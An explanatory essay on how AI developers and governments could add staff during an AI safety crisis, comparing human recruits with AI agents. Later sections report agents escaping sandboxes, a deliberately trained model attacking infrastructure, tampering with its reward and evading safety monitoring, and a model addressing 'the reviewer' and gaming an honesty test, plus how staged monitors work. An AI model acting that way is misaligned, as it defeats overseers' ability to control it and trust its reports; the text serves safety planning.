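Better security may make the next transfer harder, too. New hires at Microsoft said that waiting for permissions delayed their first change. Anthropic has reduced the number of people with standing access to its most sensitive systems. In a crisis, somebody will have to approve access for each newcomer, and managers should count that delay as part of the learning time.

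### Outside specialists

Some outsiders know these companies' systems almost as well as employees do. METR and Redwood Research, which provided the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, also reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a 2026 pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

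Developers can have such people in place before a crisis. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who assess the company's safety practices and have access similar to an employee's. They would also be well placed to help in an emergency, because they would have learned the systems beforehand, when teaching them didn't delay urgent work.

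However, an evaluator who spends a crisis building safeguards can't then give an independent opinion of them. It would be better for her to check safeguards that others build, especially since checkers are often harder to find than builders.

People without this background are less likely to help. A programmer from another industry wouldn't know how the developer trains its models or why its safeguards are designed as they are, and neither would someone who has just finished a training fellowship in AI safety. The fellow may know the standard ways of testing a model and could start searching for failures within days. But if the rest takes twelve weeks to learn, both would be like the newcomers in the invented case, who lost the team 30 person-weeks, though they could be very useful in the next crisis.

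Outsiders who bring their own equipment can also cause problems. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), normally without any internet connection, and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also asked them to confirm that the test's tasks are solvable and to have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision. The prompt should state which systems the model may touch, and a monitor should end any run that goes beyond them.

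A tester who already works this way can start quickly, but others have to set everything up first, which may take up all of a short crisis. Skipping the setup would not be worth the time saved, because a mistake could mean an attack on somebody else's computers.

### Government recruits

A government that needs AI specialists in a crisis faces a hiring delay before they can start learning the work. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by LawAI, a research institute for AI law and policy, examined how quickly the US government could bring them in. It found that the government employs too few AI specialists and that most of those outside government work for AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Even the faster ways of hiring them routinely take three to six months.

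Each of the three most promising legal routes has a limitation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets the government share the cost of borrowing someone, but not from a for-profit company, where much of the expertise is. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but cannot give them work that regular employees already do. Schedule A does not restrict the work in this way, but it provides no way to share costs, and government pay is far below what the specialists earn elsewhere.

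Security clearances add more time. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level of access takes six months to more than a year. Crisis work will often require clearances that only US citizens can get, which excludes a significant part of the country's AI experts. Past drug use may disqualify others.

Conflict-of-interest rules are a further obstacle for people from AI companies, who often own shares or options in their employer. They may have to sell these holdings to serve for a few weeks, and restrictions on their later work can last long after they leave. The rules exist to stop officials from profiting privately from public decisions. They would be hard to dismiss in an AI crisis, when the government may have to decide whether a company can restart training.

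In the invented case, each week before the ten newcomers arrive reduces their contribution by 8.5 person-weeks. With eight weeks until the deadline, they do more harm than good if they arrive more than about four weeks into the crisis. Recruits who take three months to hire would arrive five weeks after the crisis ended. They would help only if the crisis lasted at least 17 weeks, or about 30 weeks if hiring took six months.

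LawAI recommends preparing in advance, and its most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would vet and clear specialists before any crisis, train them together regularly, and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. If they arrived within a week and needed two more weeks to learn the situation, they would add 27.5 person-weeks in the eight-week case. The joint exercises might also mean that reservists learn faster and need less teaching, because they would already know the procedures and some of the people.

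LawAI points out that employers may resist lending specialists to a reserve corps during a crisis, when those specialists are most valuable to them. If the crisis began at an AI company, calling up its safety researchers would take experienced people away from the team that knows the problem best. The government may still need them for its own decisions, but the overall response could be slower. A corps drawn from several companies and universities would lessen this problem.

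Government teams are also small, which limits how many recruits they can teach. If each recruit takes up a quarter of one specialist's time, five specialists can teach at most 20, and only if they do no other work. LawAI's simpler proposals address part of this problem. One is to keep experts on retainer under "zero-hour" contracts, so that an agency can give a ready-made team a separate task. Another is to have each agency list the AI specialists it already employs, some of whom may be working in another department.

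### AI agents as added workers

AI agents avoid nearly all the delays that affect people. A developer can start a thousand of them in an afternoon without contracts or clearances, and they don't tire. They still need instructions and enough background to do the task, but once somebody writes these for one agent, the others can use them too.

OpenAI used agents this way during its 11-day pause in September. According to The Tribune, teams of agents tried to break out of restricted research environments and found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They combined these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and then resumed training. Human security experts who had never seen the company's systems could hardly have learned them and done the same search in 11 days.

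The search suited agents because an escape is easy to confirm. When an agent claims to have reached the internet, an engineer can repeat its steps. But agents can't do everything that follows. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the danger.

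Checking most work takes longer than checking an escape. A newcomer needs less help as the weeks pass, but an agent's output may need as much checking in the tenth week as in the first. More time therefore doesn't make up for a heavy checking load the way it does for a heavy mentoring load.

Suppose an agent does as much work in a week as one person, and a person needs a quarter of a week to check that work. If the team of 20 adds 40 agents, ten people do the checking and ten carry on with their own work. The team then gets 50 person-weeks of work done each week instead of 20. Even if all 20 people spend the first week preparing instructions and tests, by the end of the second week they will have done more than they would have without the agents.

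The gain stops at 80 agents, when everybody is checking full time. Further agents only produce work that nobody has looked at. If checking a week's output takes a full week, adding agents gains nothing, and if it takes longer, the team would do better without them. (These figures are invented. An agent may do far more than one person at some tasks and nothing useful at others.)

Anthropic reached this kind of limit in the spring, when its automated reviews of RL environments produced flags faster than people could judge them. But Mathur reports that by the end of November the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei said was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. Nobody has said how many of these were serious, how long each took to check, or how many people did the work. Still, the total suggests that checking can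 keep up with a large search if the repairs are simple enough or the team can automate much of the checking.

Other models can do some of the checking, which uses computing power instead of people's time. OpenAI now monitors its agents in stages. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which alert people only about the most serious cases. The company estimates that this uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a developer adding a hundred agents would need enough computing power for roughly twenty more to monitor them. However, the monitoring is designed to detect dangerous behaviour, so it may miss analysis that is harmless but wrong.

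OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work. If it is right, the response to a crisis will depend less on how many people are available and more on the time and skill of the few who can judge the models' results.

The same agents also shorten the time available. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the speedup. If faster development brings the next dangerous model in four weeks instead of eight, the ten human newcomers in the invented case add only 2 person-weeks instead of 36. This is part of the argument for pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to slow capability growth so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

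### When the agents may be the problem

If a crisis begins because a model has behaved dangerously, the developer may not want that model to help investigate. To test how badly such a model could behave, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked Anthropic's infrastructure and other people's. It was also willing to tamper with its reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

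A less extreme case is more likely to affect everyday work. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to score well on an honesty test by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments. An agent with habits like these might write a security report that satisfies the person checking it without having done the search properly.

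A developer can reduce this risk by giving suspect agents only work that it can check without trusting them. If an agent reports a way out of a sandbox, an engineer can try it. A report that there is no way out is much weaker evidence, because an agent hiding one would report the same thing. OpenAI said its September tests revealed no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. There is no sign that any agent held back, but OpenAI's conclusion depends on how hard the agents searched, while engineers can check the listed flaws for themselves.

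The developer can also choose a different model. When Anthropic ran its simulations on several of its public models, none behaved as badly as the one it had trained to cheat. When OpenAI simulated the evaluation from the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, while the newer Astra never did. Both companies ran these tests themselves and already knew what behaviour to look for. Two models from one company may also have learned from some of the same flawed environments, so one could overlook faults in the other. A model from another company is less likely to have the same faults, but using it means showing a competitor's system the details of the crisis.

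Checking can only partly make up for a lack of trust. In the example with 20 people and 40 agents, adding the agents helped because checking each one's work took only a quarter of a week. If the staff distrust the agents so much that they redo everything, the gain disappears.

Anthropic will soon face a milder version of this choice with every new model. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period after training a model more capable than any before it. During that period, the model can't be used for research to make later models more capable, but it can work on security, alignment and safety once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Safety teams will therefore get the strongest available agents first, when people have the least experience of how those agents behave.
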